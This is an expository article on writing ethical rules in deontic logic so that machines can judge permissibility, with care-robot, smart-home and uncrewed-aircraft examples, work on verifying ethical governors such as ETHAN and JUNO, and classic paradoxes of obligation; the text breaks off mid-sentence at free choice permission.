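# Writing ethical principles in formal logic so that machines can judge what is permissible

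## What it takes to state an ethical rule in logic

Machine ethics studies how to build machines that treat people in ethically acceptable ways. One approach is to write ethical principles in formal logic. A designer states a principle as a formula and describes a situation in the same notation, and a program then derives whether an action is permitted, forbidden or required. The notation comes largely from deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, which philosophers have been developing since the 1950s.

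Writing rules in logic is one of several ways to give a machine an ethics. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, trace the usual classification to a 2005 paper by the philosopher Colin Allen and two co-authors. In a top-down system, the designers take a principle from moral theory and the machine applies it. In a bottom-up system, the machine learns how to behave from cases people have labelled or from trial and error. Hybrids mix the two, for instance by learning from data how good or bad outcomes are and then applying a fixed principle to those values. Tolmeijer and colleagues found 48 machines across these categories, counting only designs detailed enough to build.

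Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, credits Selmer Bringsjord's group with the first rule-based governor in formal logic, built in 2006. A governor is a module that checks each plan a machine makes and blocks any that would break a rule. In the same year, Michael Anderson's group built a medical adviser that worked out general rules from training cases. If a patient refused an antibiotic that might save their life, the program advised the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind. The duties it weighed came from a standard theory of biomedical ethics rather than from the cases, and nobody tried the program on a real ward.

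### A care robot and its rule

Take a robot that helps the nurses in a hospital and can read the patients' records. Its instruction runs as follows. The robot must not disclose a patient's data, except in an emergency, and if it does disclose them, it must notify the patient. A nurse would find nothing difficult in this. A program needs it in pieces, and the smallest pieces are propositions, statements that are either true or false:

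- d: the robot discloses the patient's data
- e: there is an emergency
- n: the robot notifies the patient

Logicians join propositions with ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then"). The formula d ∧ ¬n describes a robot that discloses the data and keeps quiet about it, but doesn't mark this conduct as wrong. That requires three more signs: O for "it is obligatory that", P for "it is permitted that" and F for "it is forbidden that". The instruction then becomes three formulas.

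- ¬e → F d: if there is no emergency, disclosure is forbidden.
- e → P d: if there is an emergency, disclosure is permitted.
- O(d → n): it is obligatory that, if the robot discloses, it notifies.

Translating the rule into logic requires choices that the English leaves open. One could equally write the duty to notify as d → O n, "if the robot discloses, then notifying is obligatory". The two versions have different implications once the robot has broken a rule, and deontic logicians have argued since the 1960s over how to write such conditional duties.

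The letter e hides another difficulty, because it does not record whose emergency it is. On a ward with twenty patients, a cardiac arrest in room 4 would make e true and so lift the ban on the records of the patient in room 7. Predicates cure this. A predicate is a sentence with a gap in it, such as E(x), "x is in an emergency", or D(x), "the robot discloses x's data". A quantifier then states how many things fill the gap: ∀x means "for every x" and ∃x means "for at least one x". The prohibition becomes

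∀x (¬E(x) → F D(x))

or "for every patient x, if x is not in an emergency, disclosing x's data is forbidden". Given the further fact that a patient called Adams is in no emergency, the program can put Adams in place of x and conclude that disclosing Adams's data is forbidden, whatever is happening in room 4.

In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) wrote part of the European Union's data protection regulation in this style. Under one formula, for every person and every item of data, if the person is European and the data belong to that person, the regulation protects the data. Another makes it obligatory to process all protected data lawfully. If an item belongs to a European called Peter, it follows that whoever handles the item ought to process it lawfully.

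In these formulas the variables range over individuals, such as patients and items of data. A quantifier can also range over properties. Suppose the robot's database has one entry for Adams, a, and another for an unnamed "patient 12", b, and the question is whether they are the same person. Leibniz held that things are identical if they share all their properties, which in symbols is

∀X (X(a) ↔ X(b))

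where ↔ means "if and only if" and X stands for any property at all, being diabetic, say, or having arrived on Tuesday. A logic with such quantifiers is a second-order logic. It can express a good deal that quantification over individuals cannot, at some cost in what a program can settle automatically.

### Obligation and ideal worlds

The signs O (obligatory), P (permitted) and F (forbidden) need rules of their own, and it is easy to choose bad ones. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published axioms for "ought" in 1926. Karl Menger later showed that these axioms imply that something ought to be the case exactly when it is the case, so adding "ought" to a statement makes no difference to whether it is true.

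Modern deontic logic begins in 1951 with an article by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1956 in the reprint) has a single undefined notion, permission. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if its omission is forbidden. Von Wright applied these words to kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, while most later systems apply them to propositions. Later systems also tend to start from obligation, and the definitions then run:

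- P p means ¬O¬p: p is permitted if it is not obligatory that not-p.
- F p means O¬p: p is forbidden if it is obligatory that not-p.

Von Wright modelled his logic on the logic of necessity and possibility. Obligation resembles necessity, and permission resembles possibility. But whatever is necessary is true, whereas people and machines often fail to do what is obligatory. So the logic must not let a robot infer p from O p ("p is obligatory").

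Possible worlds give the operators a precise meaning consistent with this limit. A possible world is a complete way things might be, in which every proposition is either true or false. Relative to any given world, some worlds are ideal, meaning that everything obligatory in the given world holds in them. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) calls them "acceptable".) O p is true at a world if p is true in all of its ideal worlds, P p is true if p is true in at least one of them, and F p is true if p is true in none. If the ward is quiet and disclosure is forbidden, the robot does not disclose in any ideal world. It may still disclose in the actual world, which need not be ideal.

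Every world must also have at least one ideal world. If a world had none, O p would be true there for every p, because there would be no ideal world where p is false.

This picture corresponds exactly to the axioms and rules of standard deontic logic, the most studied system in the field. It keeps ordinary propositional logic, including modus ponens (from p and p → q, infer q), and adds three principles about obligation.

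| Principle | In symbols | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| K | O(p → q) → (O p → O q) | If a conditional is obligatory, and its "if" part is obligatory too, then so is its "then" part. |
| D | O p → ¬O¬p | Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. |
| Necessitation | If p is a theorem, so is O p | Whatever logic alone can prove is obligatory. |

Principle D follows from the condition that every world has an ideal world. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would have to be true in that ideal world, which is impossible.

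The rule of necessitation makes every theorem obligatory, which looks odd. For example, it gives the robot a duty to either disclose the data or not disclose them, which it cannot fail to meet. Von Wright did not accept the rule in 1951 because he saw no logical reason to call a tautology obligatory or a contradiction forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it mainly as a convenience that keeps the system within a well-understood family of modal logics. The rule is harmless if it is applied only to theorems. If it were applied to ordinary facts, any disclosure the robot made would count as obligatory.

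### Proofs and countermodels

A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is a premise, an axiom or the result of applying an inference rule to earlier formulas. Suppose the patient is sedated and another ward rule forbids the robot to contact sedated patients. Notifying the patient is then forbidden, written F n. The remaining question is what this implies for disclosure.

1. O(d → n), the duty to notify.
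2. O¬n, the ban on contact, with F written out by its definition.
3. (d → n) → (¬n → ¬d), a truth of propositional logic.
4. O((d → n) → (¬n → ¬d)), from line 3 by necessitation.
5. O(d → n) → O(¬n → ¬d), from line 4 by K and modus ponens.
6. O(¬n → ¬d), from lines 1 and 5 by modus ponens.
7. O¬n → O¬d, from line 6 by K and modus ponens.
8. O¬d, from lines 2 and 7 by modus ponens.

So disclosure is forbidden. Von Wright's laws of "commitment" include the general rule that an act is forbidden if it commits someone to a forbidden act. In his example, it is forbidden to promise to do something forbidden.

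If the sedated patient also has an emergency, the exception gives P d, which is defined as ¬O¬d and so contradicts line 8. The hospital's four norms cannot all hold in this situation, although a committee reading them one at a time might well have approved each. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the robot could then "prove" any obligation.

Showing that a conclusion does not follow requires a countermodel, a set of worlds in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. A failed attempt at a proof is not enough. For example, the three original formulas, without the ban on contact, do not require the robot to disclose in an emergency. In the countermodel, there is an emergency in the actual world, which has two ideal worlds. The robot discloses and notifies in one of them and does neither in the other. (Each of the two can serve as its own ideal world.)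 Disclosure is permitted because it happens in one ideal world, and the duty to notify holds because neither ideal world contains disclosure without notice. But O d is false because the robot does not disclose in one of the ideal worlds. The hospital's rule therefore allows the robot to withhold a record from an emergency doctor. If the hospital wants to require disclosure, it must add a norm.

In the same model, disclosing is permitted and so is not notifying, but disclosing without notifying is forbidden. A combination of acts can be forbidden even when each act is permitted alone, so a designer cannot give the robot a list of allowed acts and leave it to combine them.

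Programs carry out both kinds of search. A theorem prover looks for a proof, and a model finder looks for a model or a countermodel. Benzmüller and colleagues use Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that can call on both. Its language is higher-order logic (HOL), which allows quantification over individuals, properties, properties of properties and so on. They define a proposition as a property of worlds, and O p as the property a world has when p is true at every world ideal from its standpoint. This turns every deontic formula into an ordinary quantified statement about worlds, which existing provers can handle, so they don't build a new prover for deontic logic. Once they stipulate that every world has an ideal world, principle D is a theorem.

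With these tools, a designer can check whether a particular obligation follows from a set of norms. A prover may find the derivation, and if there is none, a model finder may produce a situation in which the obligation fails. The designer can also check whether the set is consistent, which a single model is enough to show, and whether a robot's intended action complies with it. If the action does not comply, the designer will want to know which norm it violates.

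Stating an ethical rule in logic does not guarantee that a machine can answer every question about it. Von Wright's 1951 system has a decision procedure by truth tables, which settles any question in finitely many steps. He warned that with quantifiers, such a procedure exists for many interesting cases but not for all. Higher-order logic as a whole is undecidable, so a search for an answer may never end. Benzmüller and colleagues report that this was often not a problem in their case studies.

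### Why write the rules down

Formal ethical rules are appealing largely because they let people check a machine's actions before it takes them. In the design that Benzmüller and colleagues favour, a separate ethical reasoner tests each critical action that the rest of the system proposes against explicit norms. The planner that proposes the action may be a neural network whose workings nobody can follow, but that matters less if the action is first checked against a formula that people can read, and if the reasoner can cite the norm that an action would have broken.

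Explicit rules also make it possible to verify a system, which means proving mathematically that it meets its specification. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a robot that chooses among two or three possible tasks using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which rank the protection of humans above obedience and obedience above self-preservation. Dennis and Fisher used model checking, which automatically examines every possible run of a finite model. Their program covered every way the tasks could compare under each law and confirmed that the robot endangered itself only when each alternative would have harmed a human or disobeyed an order. Purely learned systems are much harder to check this way, and Dennis and Fisher think formally verifying them may be out of reach for now. They also state that their result concerns the implementation and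 leaves open whether Asimov's laws match what the people affected care about.

Critics doubt that anyone can write the right rules in advance. Nallur objects that designers must choose the rules beforehand, but an autonomous machine will meet situations they never imagined. He adds that even simple contradictions among the rules make it hard to guarantee behaviour. The sedated patient is a small example of this. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) lists a lack of adaptability as one weakness of the top-down approach. Some principles also rest on judgements that are very hard to reduce to conditions a program can test. Nallur gives the example of the laws of war, which require force to be proportionate. He thinks no known ethical governor could assess proportionality.

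Dennis and Fisher, who favour explicit rules, modelled a smart home in which such a rule failed. The home controlled the lights and could start an evacuation. It followed a version of the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic moral theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of the doctrine's conditions is that no bad consequence may be the means to a good one. The residents' safety had a value of 10, and having the lights on had a value of −1 because it used electricity. When a fire broke out at night, the residents needed the lights on to see their way out. The lights therefore counted as a bad means to a good end, so the home did not start the evacuation.

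Every line of that model was open to inspection, yet Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it. Testing the model on a specific scenario can expose such a mistake, and because the rules are explicit, one can trace it to a single number and a single condition. Agreeing on a repair was harder, and at first the designers could not. They now lean towards treating the electricity used as a further effect of the lights being on, which takes it off the causal path to the evacuation.

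## Permitted unless it violates a principle

Many designs for an ethical machine rest on the general rule that an action A is permitted in context C unless it violates an ethical principle. A context is the set of facts under which someone judges the action, such as a quiet ward at night or an aircraft about to land. The rule saves designers from writing a separate norm for everything a machine may do, such as the care robot fetching water, opening a door or calling a nurse. But logic can express "permitted unless" in at least three ways, which give different answers when the program lacks a fact or the designers have left out a norm.

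### Three ways to write the rule

Let V(A, C) mean that action A violates at least one principle in context C, and Perm(A, C) that A is permitted there. One version of the rule is an equivalence:

Perm(A, C) ↔ ¬V(A, C)

Strictly, the English means only that an action is permitted if it violates no principle. The equivalence adds that an action that violates a principle is not permitted, which most designers will also want. To use the formula, a program has to prove ¬V(A, C), which means showing for every principle that A does not violate it.

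Suppose the care robot is about to disclose a patient's data and will notify the patient. Disclosure then violates the principle exactly when there is no emergency, or V(disclose, C) ↔ ¬e. Now suppose the heart monitor is unplugged, and the robot can prove neither e nor ¬e. It then can't use the equivalence to prove that disclosure violates the principle or that it doesn't.

Another version uses negation as failure, which treats a statement as false because the program cannot prove it. Logic programming languages such as Prolog work this way. The rule becomes:

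Perm(A, C) if the program cannot prove V(A, C)

The program searches for a violation and, if it finds none, concludes that the action is permitted. What happens with the monitor unplugged depends on how the designer wrote the principle. "Disclosure is a violation if there is no emergency" has two readings for such a program:

- Disclosure is a violation if the program can prove that there is no emergency.
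- Disclosure is a violation if the program cannot prove that there is an emergency.

The two rules would sound the same to a nurse, but the robot may disclose under the first reading, where it finds no violation, and not under the second, where it finds one.

A program that uses negation as failure may also have to withdraw a conclusion when it gets a new premise, which never happens in classical logic. Under the first reading, the robot loses its permission once someone plugs the monitor in and it shows a normal heartbeat, because the robot can then prove that there is no emergency.

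The remaining version is an express permission, a norm that grants something, such as the hospital's formula e → P d ("if there is an emergency, disclosure is permitted"). Here the program concludes that an action is permitted only if it can derive the permission from such a norm. With the monitor unplugged, it cannot derive e and so cannot derive P d, but this doesn't mean that disclosure is forbidden.

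### Weak and strong permission

An action is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if some norm expressly allows it. Von Wright drew this distinction in *Norm and Action* (1963). For him, a strong permission requires that an authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, in *Normative Systems* (1971), defined both kinds of permission relative to a body of norms. If N is the set of norms, and N ⊢ p means that p follows from N, the definitions are roughly:

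- A is weakly permitted if N ⊬ F A: no prohibition of A follows from the norms.
- A is strongly permitted if N ⊢ P A: a permission of A follows from the norms.

Alchourrón and Bulygin applied the distinction to the legal maxim that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. If "permitted" means weakly permitted, the maxim is true but empty, because it means only that what is not forbidden is not forbidden. In the strong sense, the maxim means that the law contains a permission for every act it does not forbid, which may well be false. Either way, a judge cannot use the maxim alone to determine what the law is on a matter that the lawmakers never considered.

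The care robot has the same problem. Suppose it is short of storage and could delete a patient's allergy record to make room. Call this action x. The hospital's norms forbid disclosure outside an emergency, permit it in an emergency and require notice afterward, but they don't cover deletion.

A countermodel shows that F x does not follow. On a quiet ward, there is one ideal world, in which the robot discloses nothing and deletes the record. All three norms hold, and the deletion is not forbidden because it happens in an ideal world. It is therefore weakly permitted, although it could kill the patient at the next dose of penicillin. A second countermodel, in which the robot leaves the record alone in the ideal world, shows that P x does not follow either. All three norms still hold, but no ideal world contains the deletion, so it is not strongly permitted.

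| Version of the rule | Disclosure, when the robot cannot tell whether there is an emergency | Deleting the allergy record |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | No verdict | Permitted, if the designer has declared the list of violations complete |
| Negation as failure, with a violation only if the program can prove there is no emergency | Permitted | Permitted |
| Express permission | No permission derived | No permission derived |

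If programmers declare the list of violations complete, the program will treat any violation they forgot to list as permitted. If they forgot deletion, for example, the program can prove that deletion is not on the list, and it validly concludes that the robot may go ahead.

Strong permission avoids this, but it can clash with later prohibitions. Suppose the hospital bans all release of psychiatric notes. If disclosure in an emergency was only weakly permitted, the ban ends that permission for psychiatric notes, and the norms remain consistent. If the norm e → P d granted the permission, disclosing these notes in an emergency is both permitted and forbidden, and the hospital has to say which norm takes priority.

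### Forbidden unless shown to be permissible

A designer who worries about unlisted harms can reverse the default and forbid whatever the program cannot prove permissible. This forbids the robot from deleting the allergy record, but it also forbids fetching water until someone writes a norm that allows it. Olson's formalisation of Kant uses this restrictive default too.

In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) describes a similar choice between a permissive standard of good conduct, which accepts any behaviour that is desirable or neutral, and a restrictive one, which accepts only behaviour that is unambiguously desirable. Jilk adds that an agent can follow a set of rules only if, after any acceptable history and whatever the agent perceives next, there is at least one acceptable way to continue. Jilk calls a set of rules that meets this condition viable.

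A default prohibition can easily fail this condition. If a fire breaks out on the ward and no norm mentions fires, the robot may not leave, because no norm permits leaving. It may not stay either, unless someone has remembered to permit waiting. Designers therefore usually exempt inaction from the prohibition, which assumes that inaction does no harm. That assumption is reasonable for a robot with a full disk but not for one beside a choking patient, and an aircraft in flight has no inactive state to default to.

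### ETHAN and its ranking of principles

Many ethical governors treat principles as hard limits. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes one that Ronald Arkin's group designed for autonomous weapons. It vetoes any proposed use of lethal force that violates a prohibition or leaves an obligation unfulfilled. That works if holding fire is always an option. But when an aircraft is running out of fuel, every landing site may put something at risk, and a governor that vetoed every landing would leave the aircraft without a plan.

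*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) presents ETHAN, an agent that chooses among plans according to an ethical policy. Its test cases involve uncrewed aircraft. ETHAN is a "belief-desire-intention" agent, a program that explicitly records the information it treats as true, its goals, and which of those goals it is currently pursuing.

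ETHAN's designers write an ethical principle as Eφ, where φ is a formula of propositional logic. Eφ means that φ is a principle in force, and the agent counts it as unethical to cause or allow ¬φ. If φ is "no person comes to harm", an aircraft violates the principle by hitting someone or by letting someone come to harm.

A policy is a finite set of principles with a ranking, written Pol = ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩. The ranking covers every pair of principles and allows ties. Eφ₁ ≥ Eφ₂ means that violating φ₁ is no more unethical than violating φ₂, so the principles at the top are the least serious to violate. Every policy also includes an empty principle, Eφ₀, which always holds and ranks strictly above the rest, so violating any other principle is worse than violating none.

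The agent also needs to know which actions violate which principles, and that depends on the context. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when an aircraft is on the ground and be harmless when it is in the air. A 2013 forerunner by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, records this link in the form

E(c, φ, i)

where c is the context, φ is a concrete outcome that counts as a breach in that context, and i is a whole number that gives its rank. While an aircraft lines up for take-off, for example, a collision with people has rank 3 and a collision with a crewed aircraft has rank 4. In this notation the larger number marks the more serious breach.

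Between two plans, the 2013 agent prefers the one whose most serious breach has the lower rank. If those ranks are the same, it moves down to the first rank where the plans differ and prefers the plan with fewer breaches there. In one example, the aircraft is low on fuel and has three options. A field with power lines involves breaches of ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, a field with people in it involves ranks 5 and 2, and an empty public road involves ranks 4 and 2. The agent rejects the field with people because only that option involves a rank 5 breach. The road and the power lines tie at rank 4, so the agent chooses the road, which has no rank 3 breach.

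The method does not measure how badly a plan violates a principle, so a tiny risk of slightly injuring one person counts for more than the certain destruction of any number of empty buildings.

### The emergency landing

Dennis and Fisher give a simpler version of the landing case in their 2024 paper. It has four principles: do not harm people (f₁), do not harm animals (f₂), do not damage yourself (f₃) and do not damage property (f₄). The policy ranks them

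f₄ > f₃ > f₂ > f₁

so damage to property is the least serious violation and harm to people the most serious. Four plans may be available to the aircraft.

| Plan | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Land in a field with overhead power lines | f₄ (property) |
| Land in a field containing people | f₁ (people) |
| Land on an empty public road | f₄ (property) |
| Land in an empty field | None |

There are 15 possible combinations of these plans with at least one plan available. In the eight that include the empty field, the aircraft lands there. In six more, the empty field is unavailable but the road, the power lines or both are available, so the aircraft damages property rather than harming people. If both the road and the power lines are available, the policy does not favour either, because each plan violates only f₄. In the remaining case, the only plan is the field with people in it, and the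 aircraft lands there.

That last landing violates the most serious principle in the policy, so it is not permitted under the rule "permitted unless it violates a principle". ETHAN selects it anyway because no better option is available. When no action is permissible, a list of permitted actions is empty, but the agent can still use the ranking to choose.

The rule about unlisted harms still applies to ETHAN, both in normal operation and when new plans are ranked. Dennis and colleagues assume that the aircraft's ordinary plans are ethical by default, since engineers have verified them against the Rules of the Air, the code that pilots follow. ETHAN requests new plans from an outside planner only when it has no plan left or the current one is not working. The planner attaches a list of breaches to each new plan, and plans with an empty list rank above all others. If the planner overlooks a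 harm, the ranking will favour the plan that causes it.

### What model checking proved

The 2013 paper tests the agent, ETHAN, against an erratic intruder aircraft approaching head-on. The Rules of the Air require ETHAN to turn right, and it does, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three more plans: turn left, make an emergency landing or return to base. ETHAN turns left first, since that breaks only the turn-right rule. When the intruder matches the turn, ETHAN heads back to base, which risks a collision with other aircraft. An emergency landing would carry the same risk and involve two further breaches.

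Model checking then covered every order in which these plans might succeed or fail, with the intruder free to appear or vanish at any moment. Dennis and colleagues verified one property for each concern. For the most serious, a collision with another aircraft (φ₄), the property is:

□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate({φ₄}))

Here □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes". The formula means that whenever the agent believes its chosen plan risks such a collision, it also believes that every other untried plan does. Together, the four properties show that the agent commits a breach only when every alternative involves a breach at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

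Dennis and Slavkovik explain in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* that, for later checks, the researchers replaced the emergency planner with a component that generated plans at random and labelled them with any combination of violations. This meant the result no longer depended on the particular plans in one story.

All these proofs concern the agent's choice given its beliefs. In the 2016 paper, Dennis and colleagues claim only that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". That qualification matters in the 2013 program, where one rule again uses negation as failure. Under this rule, the agent concludes that all is well if it does not believe that the brakes have failed. If the brakes failed and a broken sensor never reported it, the agent would still conclude that all was well, and every verified property would still hold.

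These proofs also cannot detect a wrong ranking. In another scenario from the same paper, an aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. It can swerve left into the runway lights, swerve right towards a member of staff, or continue straight on towards a crewed aircraft. The text ranks damage to the aircraft itself at 1 and a collision with the crewed aircraft at 4, and ETHAN swerves left. But the abridged program listing reverses the four ranks, so that hitting the crewed aircraft gets 1, probably because of a slip in preparing the listing. Under the paper's definition, the best plan with those numbers is to continue straight on into the crewed aircraft. An agent that did so would still pass a check that it always takes the least unethical plan by its own ranking.

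A check against a specific scenario where people already agree on the right answer would catch the error. Dennis and Fisher count such scenarios as a separate class of test, which checks whether the designers have identified the right rules. Their example is the emergency landing.

### Asimov's laws and the hole in the grid

The check on Asimov's laws mentioned earlier used a similar method. The robot shares a space with a person and objects that may be safe or dangerous. If the person seems to be heading for danger, a planner suggests points where the robot could intercept them, and each point becomes a candidate task. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues put a separate ethical layer on top of the robot's ordinary controller to moderate its actions.

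For the proof, the researchers ran the governor on its own. Under each law, one task may be better than another, worse or equally good, so two tasks and three laws give 27 cases. Adding a third task makes three pairs to compare and raises the number to as many as 19,683. Such growth is a persistent problem for model checking.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, tried to prove something about what happens to the people as well. They modelled a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, a robot heading for a goal, and two humans who might walk towards the hole. The robot simulates each possible move, discards those that are worse for humans, and then discards those that are worse for itself. It takes the remaining move that brings it closest to its goal.

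Model checking confirmed that the robot always reached its goal, but not that the humans always stayed out of the hole. In some positions, the hole lay between the robot and the human, and the robot had no safe path to the human. The team could prove only the narrower property that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

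The model's results also differed from those of the original laboratory experiments, in which small robots stood in for the humans. In the laboratory, the rescuer always succeeded when it had one human to save, but when it had two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. In the model, the first human never fell in. Dennis and Slavkovik attributed most of the disagreement to differences between the modelled environment and the real one. The researchers had also rewritten the robot's decision program for the model checker, so the proof did not cover the program that ran in the laboratory.

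Other researchers give the model checker or prover different inputs. Mermet, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, derives a set of formal properties from an ethical rule that orders conflicting moral rules. One can then try to prove that an agent's behaviour has those properties. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, automatically build a model of an autonomous system from obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions. They then query the model in temporal logic, the logic of "always" and "eventually", and test whether the computation is feasible.

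### Guard formulas for changing contexts

The 2013 agent could be in only one context at a time, and its designers had to know all the contexts in advance. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping contexts would cause problems. Suppose φ₁ is less serious than φ₂ in one context and less serious than φ₃ in another. If both contexts apply at once, these rankings don't determine whether φ₂ or φ₃ is more serious, so the agent cannot compare a plan that violates φ₂ with one that violates φ₃.

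In 2021 some of the same researchers proposed a more flexible arrangement in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues). It attaches a guard formula to each part of the agent's ethics that depends on context. A context specification is a pair ⟨φ, f⟩, where φ is the guard and f is a function that updates the agent's values. The agent regularly refreshes its beliefs and applies f whenever they make φ true.

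The simplest example is a smart home that decides every ten minutes whether to switch off the lights. Switching them off has a value of 1 because it saves electricity. Poor visibility has a value of −10 during the day and in the evening, and 0 at night, when people are asleep. The home switches the lights off if the total is above 0.

- In the evening, switching off causes poor visibility. The total is 1 − 10 = −9, so the lights stay on.
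- At night, switching off also causes poor visibility, but nobody minds. The total is 1 + 0 = 1, so the lights go off.
- During the day, people can see without the lights. The total is 1, so the lights go off.

In the full system, called JUNO, several guards can be true at once. JUNO starts from a default set of values and applies every update whose guard holds. The researchers require that any two updates that can apply at the same time agree on every value they both set. This rules out conflicts between contexts, and the researchers leave resolving real conflicts to future work.

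JUNO evaluates its guards by negation as failure, which means it treats anything the agent does not believe as false. If the care robot had a guard for emergencies and its monitor were unplugged, the guard would be false and the ordinary ban on disclosure would stay in force. That may be the cautious result for privacy, but if a house's smoke detector were broken, the same rule would keep the fire context from applying even during a fire.

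Dennis and colleagues used model checking to prove a safety property for a JUNO agent that controls a house:

□(B(fire) → ◊D(evacuate))

The sign ◊ means "eventually" and D means that the agent has attempted an action. So whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it will eventually try to evacuate. The property held through every sequence of changing contexts, both for an agent that adds up utilities and for one that applies a Kantian test. The smart home that refused to evacuate used a third test, the doctrine of double effect. The formula sets no deadline for the attempt and does not apply to a fire the agent has not noticed.

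The Kantian version's test can only rule actions out, so it cannot rank the ones it permits. On an evening when the children are quiet, it rules out nothing, and turning on the lights and evacuating the house are equally permissible. The researchers had to add the utilitarian calculation to choose between them. If the test rules out every action, JUNO does nothing, which again relies on inaction being safe.

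### Can a program check any agent?

These proofs concern small models of particular agents. Jilk proves that no program could do the same for every agent.

In Jilk's model, an agent acts, perceives something, acts again and so on. A history is a finite record of these actions and perceptions, and a set of rules divides all histories into good and bad. The rules must be viable, and they must accept some histories but not all. An agent complies if, after every good history, its next action keeps the history good. The theorem is that no algorithm can correctly decide for every agent whether it complies.

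Since the rules are viable, some way of choosing actions complies with them, and since they are not trivial, some other way does not. Compliance is therefore a property that some programs have and others lack, and it depends only on a program's outputs for its inputs. The result then follows from Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can decide any such property for all programs.

Suppose the care robot runs some unrelated computation in the background, one step per cycle, and discloses Adams's data if the computation ever finishes. Deciding whether the robot ever breaks the rule then requires deciding whether the computation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every computation.

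None of this contradicts the results for ETHAN. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all agents, whereas a model checker examines one agent with finitely many possible states. It can visit all 54 states of the intruder scenario and then stop. Jilk also concedes that the theorem does not rule out proving by hand that a particular agent complies. For example, it is easy to prove that an agent that never acts complies with rules that allow inaction.

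Dennis and colleagues needed a finite grid because the original robot moved in a physical space with potentially infinitely many states, but a proof about the grid applies to the robot only as far as the grid resembles that space. The proof also covers only the checked version of the agent. Jilk points out that every change to the code requires a new proof, and that a proof about an agent that learns must allow for every history of inputs the agent might learn from.

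Jilk thinks it would be easier to verify a governor that lets an action through only if it conforms to the rules. Such a governor can stay the same while the agent behind it learns, but it needs rules that a program can always apply. That may exclude some good behaviour, since for some rules no algorithm can decide whether an action conforms. Jilk's example is an agent that builds its own successor. To approve the design, the governor would have to decide whether the successor will always comply, which the theorem shows is undecidable in general.

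Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, also argues that checks before deployment are not enough for agents that learn, or for systems that other agents can join and leave. Costantini proposes that the agent keep checking itself while it runs. The designer writes conditions that should hold over specified periods, and the agent tests them when needed or at set intervals. If a condition fails, the agent takes a countermeasure, and may even replace one of its own software components. The designer still has to choose which conditions to monitor, so these checks can also miss a harm that nobody thought of.

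## Why a simple operator for obligation fails

In standard deontic logic, a statement is obligatory if it holds in every ideal world. This reading leads to conclusions that hardly anyone accepts, and a machine that reasoned with it would draw them too. Several depend on a rule called inheritance. If p → q is a theorem, then so is O p → O q, which means that every logical consequence of an obligatory statement is also obligatory. The rule follows from the axioms already given, since necessitation yields O(p → q) and K then yields O p → O q.

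### Ross's paradox

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published the best-known example in 1941. Let m mean that someone posts a letter and b mean that they burn it.

1. O m, the duty to post the letter.
2. m → (m ∨ b), a truth of propositional logic.
3. O m → O(m ∨ b), from line 2 by inheritance.
4. O(m ∨ b), from lines 1 and 3 by modus ponens.

So anyone who ought to post the letter also ought to post it or burn it. By the same reasoning, a care robot with a duty to notify a patient (n) also has a duty to notify the patient or delete their allergy record (x), and it can fulfil this second duty by deleting the record.

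Some logicians see no real paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen, who blamed an elementary confusion. It also cites Héctor-Neri Castañeda, who thought the conclusion merely sounds wrong, because nobody who knew that the letter had to be posted would say something so much weaker. Their view has merit because the original duty O m stays in force and burning the letter breaks it. A machine that checks each plan against all its duties will not burn the letter. The derived duty becomes dangerous if the machine picks one obligation from its list and looks for the easiest way to fulfil it, or if it earns a point for every duty it fulfils.

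Inheritance also produces false obligations from statements joined by "and". In Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox (1958), Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. If this is written as "it ought to be the case that Jones helps Smith and Smith has been robbed", it follows that Smith ought to have been robbed. A robot with a duty to help a patient who has fallen could likewise derive that the patient ought to have fallen.

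Logicians such as Frank Jackson and Lou Goble respond by rejecting inheritance. This blocks both derivations, but inheritance also supports inferences that people want. For example, if the robot ought to lock the drug cabinet and log the time, it ought to lock the drug cabinet. Without inheritance or some weaker substitute, a program cannot draw that conclusion.

### From one permission to every permission

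Suppose a nurse tells the robot that it may inform the doctor or the pharmacist. Most people would take this to mean that the robot may inform the doctor, may inform the pharmacist, and can choose. Philosophers call this free choice permission. As a principle it reads:

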